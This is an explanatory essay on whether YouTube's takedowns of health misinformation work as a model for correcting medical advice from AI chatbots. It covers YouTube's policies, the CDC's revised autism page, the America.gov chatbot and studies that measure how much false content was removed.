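# Is the removal of health misinformation by video platforms a usable precedent for correcting medical advice from AI chatbots?

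## What is a takedown, and how does a chatbot's answer differ from a hosted video?

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about disease, its prevention or its treatment. Video and social media platforms carry a lot of it, and some, including YouTube, have tried to limit it by removing false videos and penalizing the channels that post them. Since late 2022, people have also taken medical questions to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that compose a reply to whatever a person types. Chatbots make medical mistakes too. How useful the platforms' years of removals are as a precedent for correcting those mistakes depends first on the differences in how videos and chatbot answers are created, reach people and persist.

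Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false. YouTube uses a narrower definition of misinformation for medicine. Under its *Medical misinformation policy*, it removes content that contradicts the guidance of a local health authority (the national or regional health body) and poses a serious risk of egregious harm. The policy applies whether or not the uploader knows the content is false.

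Neither word quite fits a contextual error, which is advice that may be true in general but is wrong or incomplete for the person who asked. For example, a chatbot is right to say that most adults can take garlic supplements without trouble. But that answer is incomplete for a patient on blood thinners who is having surgery in a week, because garlic supplements can increase bleeding.

When YouTube (2023) announced its rules on cancer treatment, one example it gave of a video it would remove was one making the false claim that "garlic cures cancer". People can die if they act on such claims. The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, cites a 2017 study in which Johnson and colleagues found a greater risk of death among cancer patients who used alternative or complementary treatments instead of conventional care.

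### A takedown, step by step

A takedown is the removal of a published item by the platform that hosts it. Suppose a man uploads a video to YouTube in which he says that garlic cures cancer. Software scans the video as soon as he tries to publish it, because YouTube says it receives hundreds of hours of new video every minute, too much for people to watch first. If the scan doesn't flag the video, it goes live at a single address, and recommendation software suggests it to people who have watched similar videos. YouTube may store several duplicates of the file, but one command removes them all from view. The video is now hosted content, meaning a post or video made by a user, stored by a platform and shown to many people from the same copy.

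Before YouTube can remove a video, a person or a program has to notice it. Any logged-in viewer can report the video by picking a reason from a list. Charities and government agencies in the Priority Flagger scheme can report videos in bulk, and YouTube reviews their reports sooner because they are more often right. A classifier, which is software trained on earlier human decisions to estimate whether a video breaks a rule, can also flag the video before anyone reports it.

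Flagging a video does not usually remove it. A trained reviewer checks the video against all of YouTube's written rules, whichever reason the flagger chose. The rule relevant to the garlic film prohibits claims of a guaranteed cure for cancer outside approved treatment. The reviewer also considers exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content, so a comedian who mocks garlic cures may keep his video up. Software acts alone only when YouTube is highly confident in the result, as with spam.

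If the reviewer finds a violation, the video stops playing for everyone at once, and the uploader gets an email naming the policy he broke. A first violation normally brings only a warning, and the next brings a strike, which is a recorded penalty against the channel. Under YouTube's rules, one strike stops the channel from posting for a week, a second within 90 days stops it for two weeks, and a third in the same period may end the channel permanently and remove all its other videos. The uploader can appeal, and a human reviewer then upholds or reverses the decision.

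YouTube also keeps a digital fingerprint of removed material (a short code computed from the file) and uses it to block re-uploads. The fingerprint identifies only the recording, so it can't detect a new video in which someone else says the same sentence. A classifier or a viewer has to catch that video separately.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A woman with a new cancer diagnosis might ask ChatGPT whether garlic can cure it. OpenAI is the operator, meaning the company that runs the chatbot and can change its model, filters and instructions. To answer her, OpenAI's software assembles a block of text from the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and her question, rather than retrieving a finished reply. If the chatbot searches the web, the software also adds passages from the pages it retrieves.

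The language model, a very large statistical program trained on text, takes that block and computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment, or token) that could come next. The software typically draws one word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the block and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Garlic can" the model gives "help" a probability of 40% and "cure" a probability of 0.1%. About one draw in a thousand then produces "cure", and the rest of the answer continues from there. A current chatbot will probably get such a well-known myth right. A false answer is more likely to come from a bad web page or a leading question than from an unlucky draw, though an unlucky draw is always possible.

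A chatbot produces a generated answer, which is new text that an AI model writes in reply to one prompt. The answer appears on one person's screen, and the software saves it in that person's chat log.

Her neighbor could type the same question and get a different answer, only partly by chance. The neighbor's conversation has a different history, and OpenAI also lets memories from earlier chats, a user's own written instructions and plugins shape the reply. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so that ChatGPT can draw on their medications and lab results. When the feature launched in July 2026, paying users also had access to a stronger model than users on the free plan. Answers can also change over time, because web pages change from one day to the next and the operator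 replaces its models every few months. An investigator who repeats the woman's question tomorrow and gets a sound answer therefore learns little about the answer the woman read today.

### What anyone can find, count, remove or appeal

Outsiders can find a hosted video. After YouTube changed its rules, Nabeela Khan, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, searched for garlic-and-cancer videos and found them still up, including one from January 2020 with more than 730,000 views. Khan needed no permission from YouTube, since the title, upload date, view count and speaker were all on the page. Nobody outside OpenAI can search other people's chats this way. A chatbot's answer is also less likely to draw a complaint, because fewer people see it. The video had something like 730,000 chances to reach a viewer who knew better, while the only reader of the woman's answer was the woman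 herself, who had asked because she did not know.

Counting is also easier on YouTube than with a chatbot, though the counts are less complete than they look. Besides showing view counts, YouTube estimates the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules. It samples viewed videos, has reviewers judge each one, and reports the proportion with a margin of error. Google's *Transparency Report* also gives totals for removals and appeals. An edition from early 2025 listed 9,456,987 videos removed for all reasons, not only health.

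A chatbot's operator can also use its logs to count messages by topic. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its American users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare. To count false cancer cures, OpenAI would have to judge whether the answers are true, and each is worded differently. It could do this on a sample, much as YouTube does. Outsiders can only estimate how often the chatbot errs by asking it test questions, and they cannot find out this way who received a wrong answer.

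Hosted videos and chatbot answers differ most in what removal achieves. A takedown helps by preventing future views. Removing the garlic film on its second day would keep it from almost all of its potential audience, but after four years most of that audience would already have seen it. Only the woman herself might see her chatbot's answer again, if she scrolls back. Deleting it would therefore prevent almost nothing, and the chatbot might give her neighbor the same claim in different words a minute later.

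A user who spots a bad answer from ChatGPT can report it by pressing the thumbs-down button and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI may then apply filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources in future replies. The report resembles a flag on a video, but any remedy affects later answers and leaves the reported one unchanged. On YouTube, a strike punishes the uploader, who can appeal if a reviewer makes a mistake. OpenAI's reporting instructions mention neither strikes nor appeals, and it is hard to see who they would apply to, since the false answer came from OpenAI's own product. If a filter goes too far, the next user with a legitimate question about garlic and chemotherapy loses out, but may never learn that a filter changed the reply.

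### Private, but usually on record

A chatbot's operator does not publish the chatbot's answers, but it often keeps them after users have read them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

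The legal exception has had a large effect at least once. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones, because The New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted them as possible evidence in their lawsuit against the company. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that duty ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still stores a limited set of data from April to September of that year. An operator can therefore hold an answer that the user no longer sees. However, under an arrangement with some businesses that build products on its models, OpenAI retains neither prompts nor replies, so it cannot look up a wrong answer given in those products. Where records do exist, an operator might be able to use them to reach people who received bad advice, which a video platform's removal process does not attempt.

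A chatbot's answer can also become public. If the woman posts a screenshot on social media or reads the reply aloud in a video, she has made hosted content, and takedown applies to it as it does to her other posts. ChatGPT users can also create a link to a conversation, and OpenAI warns that anyone who has the link can open it. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, a reader can report the shared page without signing in. With a shared link, OpenAI hosts one copy for many possible readers, which puts it in roughly the same position as YouTube, but removing the page does not change the model that produced the text.

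### Scale, and four tests

Most chatbot answers never become public in this way, and there are a great many of them. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) put ChatGPT's regular users at more than 800 million. One in four asked about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million people did so every day. In the same month, OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked "health and wellness" questions, perhaps a slightly wider category. By July its figure was more than 300 million. These are the company's own counts, and the categories may not match exactly, but the growth is too large for small differences between them to explain.

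Independent polling in the United States is consistent with this. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share for social media was 31%, a difference within the three-point margin of error.

At this volume, even rare errors reach many people. If 300 million people each asked one health question a week, and one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous mistake (a rate invented for illustration), 30,000 people would receive a dangerous answer each week. Those answers could be up to 30,000 different texts, with no shared web address where anyone could remove them all.

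Whether takedown is a usable precedent for correcting answers like these turns on four tests:

1. **Can the error be found?** Someone has to come across the wrong answer, or a machine has to detect it, and recognize it as wrong.
2. **Can a rule define it?** "Garlic cures cancer" fits on a list of banned claims. Advice that is dangerous only for a patient on blood thinners may not.
3. **Does the remedy stop repetition?** A fingerprint blocks the same film from coming back. A chatbot needs something that works on sentences it has not yet produced.
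4. **Does it help those already exposed?** YouTube emails the man who uploaded the garlic film. Its removal process includes no message to the people who watched it.

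## What did YouTube ban, and who decided what was false?

A platform that removes false health claims needs a written rule for its reviewers and someone to decide which claims are false. YouTube has rewritten its rule repeatedly since early 2020. It has relied on public health agencies for the medical facts, and some of those agencies have changed their positions over the same period.

### From turpentine to COVID-19 and back

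Before the pandemic, the large platforms mostly refused to remove a post just because it was false. In *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, the Stanford law professor Douek (2025) recalls executives insisting that their companies should not be "arbiters of truth". YouTube made an exception for dangerous remedies and removed videos that recommended drinking turpentine as a cure.

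YouTube began removing false claims about COVID-19 in early February 2020 and went on to write ten new policies. In Douek's account, platforms gave two reasons for treating the subject differently. False claims about the virus could lead directly to physical harm, and the companies could check them against guidance from widely trusted bodies, mainly the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, said it was easier in this field to set policies that were "a little more black and white".

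In October 2020 YouTube added a rule on COVID-19 vaccines, two months before the United States authorized the first one. On September 29, 2021, YouTube (2021) extended the rule to every vaccine in current use that local health authorities and the WHO had confirmed as safe and effective. By then the company had removed more than 130,000 videos under its COVID-19 vaccine policies, and it said that false claims about those vaccines were spilling over into claims about vaccines in general. YouTube could then remove videos claiming that approved vaccines cause autism, cancer or infertility, that vaccines do not reduce transmission, or that they contain something to track recipients.

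YouTube ended several of its COVID-19 policies in 2023, the same year it introduced its cancer rules, which forbid the claim that garlic cures cancer. It retired the remaining standalone COVID-19 policies in 2024, citing the "reduced burden of disease". It now handles claims about COVID-19 under its general medical policy, as it does claims about influenza and measles.

That left creators banned under rules that no longer existed. On September 23, 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that they could return. According to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*, the offer covers all creators whose channels YouTube ended for repeated violations of its lapsed rules on COVID-19 and election integrity. The creators YouTube had banned include Dan Bongino, a conservative commentator who was deputy director of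 the FBI by the time of the offer. The company did not immediately answer CBS News' questions about how reinstatement would work.

YouTube retired the rules because the disease had become less of a burden, and Alphabet presented the offer as a commitment to free expression. YouTube never announced in either case that the removed claims had been true. Creators who return therefore don't learn whether their old videos were accurate, and neither do the people who watched them.

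### The rule now in force

As of April 2026, YouTube removes medical misinformation about prevention and treatment. To be removed, a claim must contradict local health guidance and risk egregious harm. Reviewers work from this general standard and a set of examples. YouTube warns uploaders that the examples are incomplete, that its policies may not cover everything a health authority advises, and that it may be slow to update its policies when guidance changes.

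The plainest examples are substances. Nobody may promote these as a way to prevent or treat disease:

- Miracle Mineral Solution, a sodium chlorite product that turns into an industrial bleach when the user adds acid
- black salve, a corrosive paste
- turpentine, gasoline, diesel and kerosene
- high-grade hydrogen peroxide
- apricot seeds and amygdalin, which can release cyanide in the body
- chelation therapy for autism (chelation drugs bind metals in the blood, and doctors use them for lead poisoning)

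YouTube's rules on cancer are more detailed. Videos may not promote coffee enemas, cesium chloride, the Gerson diet or the Hoxsey herbal treatment for cancer outside clinical trials. For other treatments, including methadone and intravenous quercetin (a plant compound), YouTube instead bans claims that they are safe or effective against cancer. Videos also may not say that chemotherapy never works, that juicing gets better results, or that patients should try diet and exercise instead of approved treatment. Other rules cover abortion, infant formula and the harms of tobacco.

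YouTube lists about a dozen false vaccine claims, including that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, that vaccines alter a person's genes, and that they make people magnetic. The rules apply to videos, comments, live streams, and links to such claims on other sites.

These entries all describe claims that are false or dangerous for nearly everyone. None depends on the viewer's medicines or upcoming surgery, so the list doesn't cover contextual errors.

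YouTube's exceptions depend on who is speaking and why. It may keep a video that contains a banned claim if the video shows a congressional hearing, a campaign speech or a protest, discusses the results of a particular medical study, or condemns or mocks the claim. It also allows some first-hand accounts. A mother who describes her son's autism diagnosis soon after his MMR shot may be able to keep her video up, while a channel that repeatedly posts such stories to persuade people that the vaccine was to blame may have them removed. Most of these exceptions protect people's participation in public life. A chatbot has no first-hand experience to report and does not take part in public life as a person does, so an operator that borrowed YouTube's list of banned claims would rarely need the exceptions unless a user asked what a politician or a study said.

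The penalties allow for a first mistake. Uploaders who get a warning can take a short training course, and the warning expires if they don't break the same policy within 90 days of finishing it. If they do, they get a strike. But YouTube can close a channel after a single case of severe abuse, or if the channel exists to break a rule.

Douek quotes an earlier version of the policy, under which YouTube removed claims that contradicted local health authorities' "or the World Health Organization's" guidance. By April 2026 the policy listed only local health authorities. Previously, YouTube could remove a claim for contradicting either source, so it could rely on the WHO if a national agency was silent or had changed its position. In the policy, YouTube neither explains the change nor specifies whose guidance applies when a person in one country watches a video made in another.

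### Masks, the laboratory and bleach

Douek argues that platforms got into trouble because they treated "medical misinformation" as a coherent category, which it never was. Health authorities' own advice kept changing. Early in the pandemic, the WHO and the US Surgeon General told the public that masks were unnecessary, and some platforms banned mask advertisements. Within months, mask mandates were widespread in the United States and those platforms had to reverse their bans. Neither the platforms nor the health agencies explained the reversal well, so critics took it as proof that removing false claims means removing true ones too.

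For about four months in 2021, Facebook removed posts saying that the virus was man-made, while YouTube and Twitter allowed the theory that it had leaked from a laboratory. The companies had insisted that they were only applying authoritative guidance, but their disagreement showed how much they relied on their own judgment. Claims about the virus's origin also had little to do with the physical harm that was supposed to justify removal. Douek contrasts a man who knowingly destroys property by burning down a cell tower, because he thinks 5G signals spread the virus, with one who swallows a false cure without knowing it will hurt him. Platforms had promised to protect people like the second man, but then also began removing theories about 5G and the origin of the virus.

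Both cases are weak evidence about YouTube, because the mask bans applied to advertisements and YouTube permitted the laboratory theory. YouTube's vaccine policy is a better example. In 2021 YouTube banned the claim that vaccines "do not reduce transmission or contraction of disease". The current policy still forbids claims that vaccines have no effect on preventing disease, but its only example is about severe illness, hospitalization and death. YouTube does not say why the example changed. A likely reason is that the COVID-19 vaccines protected people much better against severe illness than against catching and passing on later variants. A reviewer who applied the 2021 wording strictly could have removed a good deal of reasonable discussion.

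None of this is a reason to leave up claims that Miracle Mineral Solution, an industrial bleach, cures autism or cancer. It doesn't, drinking it can kill, and it is hard to imagine a study showing otherwise. YouTube was removing claims about turpentine before the pandemic and still does. Douek agrees that platforms should remove posts that recommend a harmful or ineffective cure for a deadly disease, but she would leave up claims about 5G or the origin of the virus. Even with cures, she wants platforms to consider the circumstances. She cites a case in which the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation, overturned the removal of a post about hydroxychloroquine. The post was part of a political argument over whether the drug should be available, and readers could not easily get it.

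By this standard, most of YouTube's entries on substances and cancer treatments are well founded. The entries on vaccines are also well supported by research, but under YouTube's rule as written, they depend on health agencies maintaining their current positions.

### Two accounts of government pressure

Douek also criticizes the platforms for never clearly distinguishing between deferring to official guidance and letting officials make the decisions. Five years later, the two parties in Congress were still arguing over which had happened at YouTube.

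In the letter offering reinstatement, Alphabet's lawyers wrote that senior Biden administration officials had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" about pandemic videos that did not break YouTube's rules. They called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content, and said Alphabet had consistently fought such attempts.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied on October 30, 2025, in a letter to YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2025). He contrasted Alphabet's account with the committee's interviews of 20 company employees, who risked prosecution if they lied. According to Raskin, none of them described coercion. A senior executive in the unit that defines and enforces YouTube's rules had "no recollection" of changing the vaccine policy in late 2021 because of pressure from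 the administration. An employee who worked with health agencies called those partnerships voluntary. Others confirmed that by October 2020, when Donald Trump was president, YouTube had adopted its COVID-19 vaccine rule and had removed roughly 200,000 videos in its wider COVID-19 effort.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Officials can badger a company without threatening it, and its staff can truthfully say that the badgering changed no rule. Each letter also has weaknesses as evidence. Alphabet's lawyers were not under oath, and they were writing to a committee whose Republican leaders had subpoenaed the company. Within days of that letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account. Raskin picked his quotations from thousands of pages of transcripts, and several of the answers amount to "not that I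 can recall". The Supreme Court did not resolve the question either, because it ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about similar pressure on social media companies, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

The dates are more reliable than the recollections. Biden's officials cannot have caused the 2020 rules, which predate his presidency, but YouTube extended its ban to all vaccines eight months after he took office. In both accounts, YouTube's own staff wrote the rules and took the medical facts from health agencies.

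### When the authority changes its position

Until November 2025, the CDC's website said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. That month the page was changed to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim". Several CDC officials told reporters that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the agency, had rewritten the page without consulting the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who heads the department, had long blamed vaccines for autism. Good Morning America reported that a spokesperson defended the new text to ABC News as "gold standard, evidence-based science". Doctors quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*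 said that people could no longer trust the agency.

The new text exploits the difference between finding no link and proving that none exists. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, as it stood in April 2026, cites official reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. The agency concludes from this and similar gaps in the evidence that it should never have made the general statement that vaccines do not cause autism. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, only that any effect is smaller than the study could detect, so a determined skeptic can always say that researchers have not ruled it out.

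Researchers have studied the MMR vaccine far more closely. Even on the revised page, the CDC acknowledged that official reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with "a high strength of evidence", then listed objections to the underlying studies. It also kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

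The CDC edited the page again in July 2026. The revised page still described the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026), *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*.

YouTube's rule applies only to claims that contradict the local health authority, which for an American video is presumably the CDC. The rule now applies quite differently to three statements about autism.

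| Statement in a video | YouTube's policy, April 2026 | CDC's page, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism. | Banned by name | Cites reviews that found no association, then disputes the studies |
| The hepatitis B vaccine causes autism. | Banned, under an entry on all approved vaccines | Treats the question as open |
| Studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. | No specific entry, and no conflict with the CDC | Makes the same statement, almost word for word |

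Five months after the CDC's reversal, YouTube was still banning the claim about MMR. The ban is medically right, but the general standard no longer clearly supports it. The CDC has not said that MMR causes autism, so YouTube can argue that anyone who says so goes beyond the guidance. That argument is weaker for hepatitis B. A speaker who wants to frighten parents hardly needs either claim, because he can quote the CDC's own sentence.

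YouTube tells uploaders that its policies may change when guidance changes. If it followed the CDC, it would drop a ban that the research supports. If it keeps the ban whatever the CDC says, it is either making its own medical judgment or relying on one from a body that its rule does not mention. Under the older wording, it could have cited the WHO as long as the WHO rejected a link.

American policy has since moved further. By August 2026 the administration was carrying out Trump's order on childhood vaccines, which he had publicly blamed for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a connection.

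Douek describes a 2021 bill that would have put the same problem into law. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed to strip platforms of some legal immunity for "health misinformation" and have the Secretary of Health and Human Services help define the term. Klobuchar had complained that platforms were failing to remove the "Disinformation Dozen", a group of prolific spreaders of false vaccine claims. Kennedy was one of the twelve and is now Secretary, so if the bill had passed, he would have a say in the definition.

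Individuals can switch to another source. After the CDC's change, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a group run by autistic people, told its readers to rely instead on bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics and the vaccine center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (ASAN, 2025). YouTube could also switch, but it would have to justify its choice to people who trust the CDC more. Douek thinks platforms are badly placed to do this. Doctors have common methods for weighing sources against each other, while platforms had no way to explain a departure from official guidance or to choose between authorities that disagreed.

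### A chatbot needs an authority too

YouTube can avoid some of these choices by doing nothing. It can host both a pediatrician and a vaccine opponent, and it has to decide what is true only when it considers removing one of them. But when a mother asks a chatbot whether the MMR vaccine could give her baby autism, it has to answer or decline. The chatbot's operator influences that answer through its choice of training material, instructions and web sources, whether or not it writes down whom it trusts.

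On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, helped build it. The same day, Kennedy told a health summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

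In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and CBS News correspondent Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers. She also points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. If the chatbot relies on the CDC's page about autism, it can repeat that page accurately and still mislead the mother. A checker who compared the answer with official guidance, as YouTube's reviewers are supposed to do with a video, would find nothing to correct.

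The operator can also quickly change what the chatbot will discuss. At its launch, America.gov contradicted Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and presidential term limits. Weissert (2026) reported the same day, in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, that it had stopped answering some political questions. The chatbot went on debunking other claims of Trump's, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An operator could withhold or redirect answers about vaccines just as quickly. Anyone with an old copy of YouTube's policy could see that it had dropped the WHO, but people noticed the change at America.gov because reporters kept asking it the same questions on its first day.

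The choice of authority also matters more to a mother who asks a chatbot about her baby's vaccines than to someone scrolling through videos. Douek's case for leaving most false claims up depends partly on how people use social media. She writes that they go there to argue and keep company, and don't use it as they would a medical reference site. US law makes a related distinction: a state can discipline a doctor for bad advice to a patient, but not for the same opinion in a public debate. The mother is asking for advice on whether to keep tomorrow's appointment, not taking part in a debate.

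A chatbot can explain a disagreement, which a takedown cannot. It could tell a user who asks about vaccines and autism that the CDC changed its page on the subject in 2025, that the American Academy of Pediatrics rejects any link, and that large studies of the MMR vaccine have found none. The operator would still have to decide how much weight to give each of these. An answer that presented the CDC's and the Academy's positions as equally well supported would leave the user more worried than the evidence warrants.

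## How much false health content did YouTube catch, and how quickly?

In August 2021 YouTube announced that it had removed more than a million "dangerous" videos about COVID-19, according to Inquirer's *YouTube says it removed more than 1 million 'dangerous' videos on COVID-19*. We can't tell from that number whether the policy was working. Removing a million would be an excellent result if people had uploaded 1.1 million such videos, but a poor one if they had uploaded 20 million.

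The number of removals can rise even as more false videos stay on the site. If uploaders post twice as many false videos and reviewers catch the same share, both numbers double. A count of removals also omits the views each video gained before it was removed.

### Removals sorted by views

YouTube's published totals are of little use for measuring how much false health content it caught. Until the spring of 2022, it counted misinformation videos together with spam and scams, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Since then it has counted misinformation separately, but that category combines medical claims with doctored footage and election interference.

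YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, is more informative because it sorts removed misinformation videos by how many views they had gained. According to Google, it covers July to December 2025. YouTube removed 2,789 such videos in the EU in that period. Of these, 1,102 (40%) had ten views or fewer, for a combined total of at most 7,350. Another 175 had more than 10,000 views each, for a combined total of at least 1.75 million. Most of the harm that YouTube failed to prevent therefore probably came from a small number of videos that it removed late, and a simple count of removals gives these no extra weight.

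YouTube also wrote in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that its software detected 94% of "all violative content", and that it removed 75% before ten views. But YouTube can only calculate these percentages for the videos it found, so both leave out false videos that nobody noticed.

### The violative view rate

A better measure is the violative view rate, which YouTube introduced in the same announcement. It is YouTube's estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. In the last quarter of 2020 it was 0.16–0.18%, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017.

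YouTube uses software to score videos by how likely they are to break a rule. It divides them into four risk groups, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and draws a random sample of views from each. It samples the riskier groups at a higher rate because violations are too rare for a plain random sample to catch many. Reviewers judge the sampled videos, and YouTube weights the results by each group's share of all views.

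Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, called this approach "statistically sound". Google paid Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do the review. He put the margin of error for early 2021 at 0.01 percentage points on a rate of 0.18%. His approval covers only the sampling design, because he did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data.

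The rate counts views of videos that YouTube missed, if reviewers recognize them in the sample. It also weights each video by its views, so a platform can't improve the rate by deleting videos that nobody watched.

It still doesn't measure health misinformation separately, because it combines medical claims with violence, harassment and everything else that YouTube forbids. An average also doesn't show who is exposed. Someone who watches 100 videos a week would see about nine forbidden ones a year if such views were spread evenly, but a person who has just searched for cancer cures will probably see far more.

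The rate also depends on what the rules forbid. Google warns that the rate will rise when YouTube bans something new. By the same logic, it should fall when YouTube drops a rule, as YouTube did with its COVID-19 policies, even if people keep watching the same videos.

A chatbot's operator could sample its answers this way, taking more of those about drug doses or chest pain than of those about vitamins. Doctors could grade the sample, and the operator could publish an error rate without revealing anyone's conversation. As Barnett says of YouTube, such a rate measures a problem but doesn't fix it. It would not identify the people outside the sample who had received bad advice.

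### What outsiders found by tracking videos

Researchers who wanted figures for particular kinds of misinformation had to collect their own videos and keep checking whether they were still online. The longest such record comes from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia. In 2021 its researchers studied how YouTube's recommendations can trap people in "misinformation bubbles" and labeled each video as promoting misinformation, debunking it or neutral. They then checked every week for three years whether each video was still available.

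KInIT's *Does YouTube fight misinformation videos?* found that 21.1% of the videos promoting misinformation had disappeared by the end of the study, compared with 6.4% of the debunking videos and 6.3% of the neutral ones. The last two figures are a useful baseline because people often delete their own videos or make them private. YouTube was clearly acting against misinformation, but almost four in five of the videos promoting it stayed up.

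The reasons shown on the missing pages support this reading. Among promoting videos that disappeared, YouTube had closed the whole account in 35% of cases, cited its guidelines in 21.5% and cited its terms of service in 4%. Together, these make up about 60% of the disappearances, or 13% of all promoting videos. Subtracting the neutral baseline from the 21.1% that disappeared gives a similar figure, about 15%, though both methods are rough.

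The overall figure combines two groups of videos promoting misinformation, which disappeared at very different rates. Of those the researchers had chosen in advance as "seeds" to set up the experiment, 32.2% disappeared, compared with 10.3% of those they encountered while running it. KInIT does not explain the gap, but the seeds may have been well-known examples that other people had also found and reported. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to what happens to an ordinary misleading video. The sample also covers several kinds of misinformation, not only health, and YouTube's rules may not have forbidden all of it.

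In *Characterizing Vaccination Movements on YouTube in the United States and Brazil*, Locatelli, Caetano and colleagues (2022) followed 6,648 videos from anti-vaccine channels and 10,172 from pro-vaccine channels, checking them daily from May 30 to October 3, 2021. About 16% of the anti-vaccine videos went offline in that time. The share was 34% for American channels (601 of 1,755) and 9.8% for Brazilian ones (306 of 3,121).

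Locatelli and colleagues suggest that YouTube's filters may work better in some countries. Channel closures could also explain part of the gap, because closing a channel removes all its videos at once. YouTube closed five of the American anti-vaccine channels and none of the Brazilian ones.

The removed videos were also less popular than average. In the United States they averaged about 16,000 views, compared with 58,000 for all anti-vaccine videos. Based on those averages, the removed videos made up a third of the total but had received only about a tenth of the views. In Brazil, they made up a tenth of the total and had received about a twentieth of the views. Early removal may explain some of this, since a removed video can't gain more views.

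These percentages do not measure how much forbidden material YouTube missed. The researchers classified whole channels, so a video counted as anti-vaccine if it came from an anti-vaccine channel and matched their keywords, whether or not it broke a rule. They also counted videos that users had removed themselves. The second problem is probably small, since only 47 of the pro-vaccine videos disappeared.

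Their tracking ended four days after YouTube extended its ban to all approved vaccines, too soon to test the wider ban. Two groups made quick checks afterward. A week after the announcement, First Draft, a group that monitored misinformation, searched YouTube for "vaccine" and sorted the results by views. The top 50 included a speech in which an Australian politician said that vaccinating children was child abuse. His party had uploaded it on the day of the ban, and YouTube later removed it. According to First Draft's *Vaccine misinfo stays on YouTube despite wider ban*, a video urging parents not to vaccinate children against COVID-19, made by the activist group Project Veritas, had more than 1.2 million views after eight days.

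A week is a short time to enforce a new rule across the whole site, but some anti-vaccine videos were still up six weeks after the ban. *Anti-Vaccine Content is Still Clocking Up Millions of Views on YouTube* (Gallagher, 2021) reports a check by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The ISD checked 45 YouTube links from a list that anti-vaccine activists had been sharing on the messaging app Telegram for about a year. Of these, 26 still worked, with 4.6 million views between them, and 17 of the 26 promoted the claim that vaccines are linked to autism. One was called "Vaccines-The True Weapons Of Mass Destruction". The list is not a random sample, so the results can't be generalized to YouTube as a whole. But these videos should have been among the easiest to find, since opponents of vaccination had already collected them and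 most had been online since 2014 or earlier.

### Forty-one days

None of these studies timed the removals. In *COVID-Related Misinformation on YouTube*, Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues (2020) tried to time removals during the first months of the pandemic. They collected public posts on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit that linked to about 1.1 million YouTube videos on COVID-19, then opened every link. YouTube had removed 8,105 of the videos for breaking its rules.

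A removed video's page no longer shows its view count or upload date, so the researchers used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They recovered view counts for 935 videos, which had averaged 149,825 views before removal, or about 140 million in total. They could also estimate how long 420 videos had been online, an average of 41 days.

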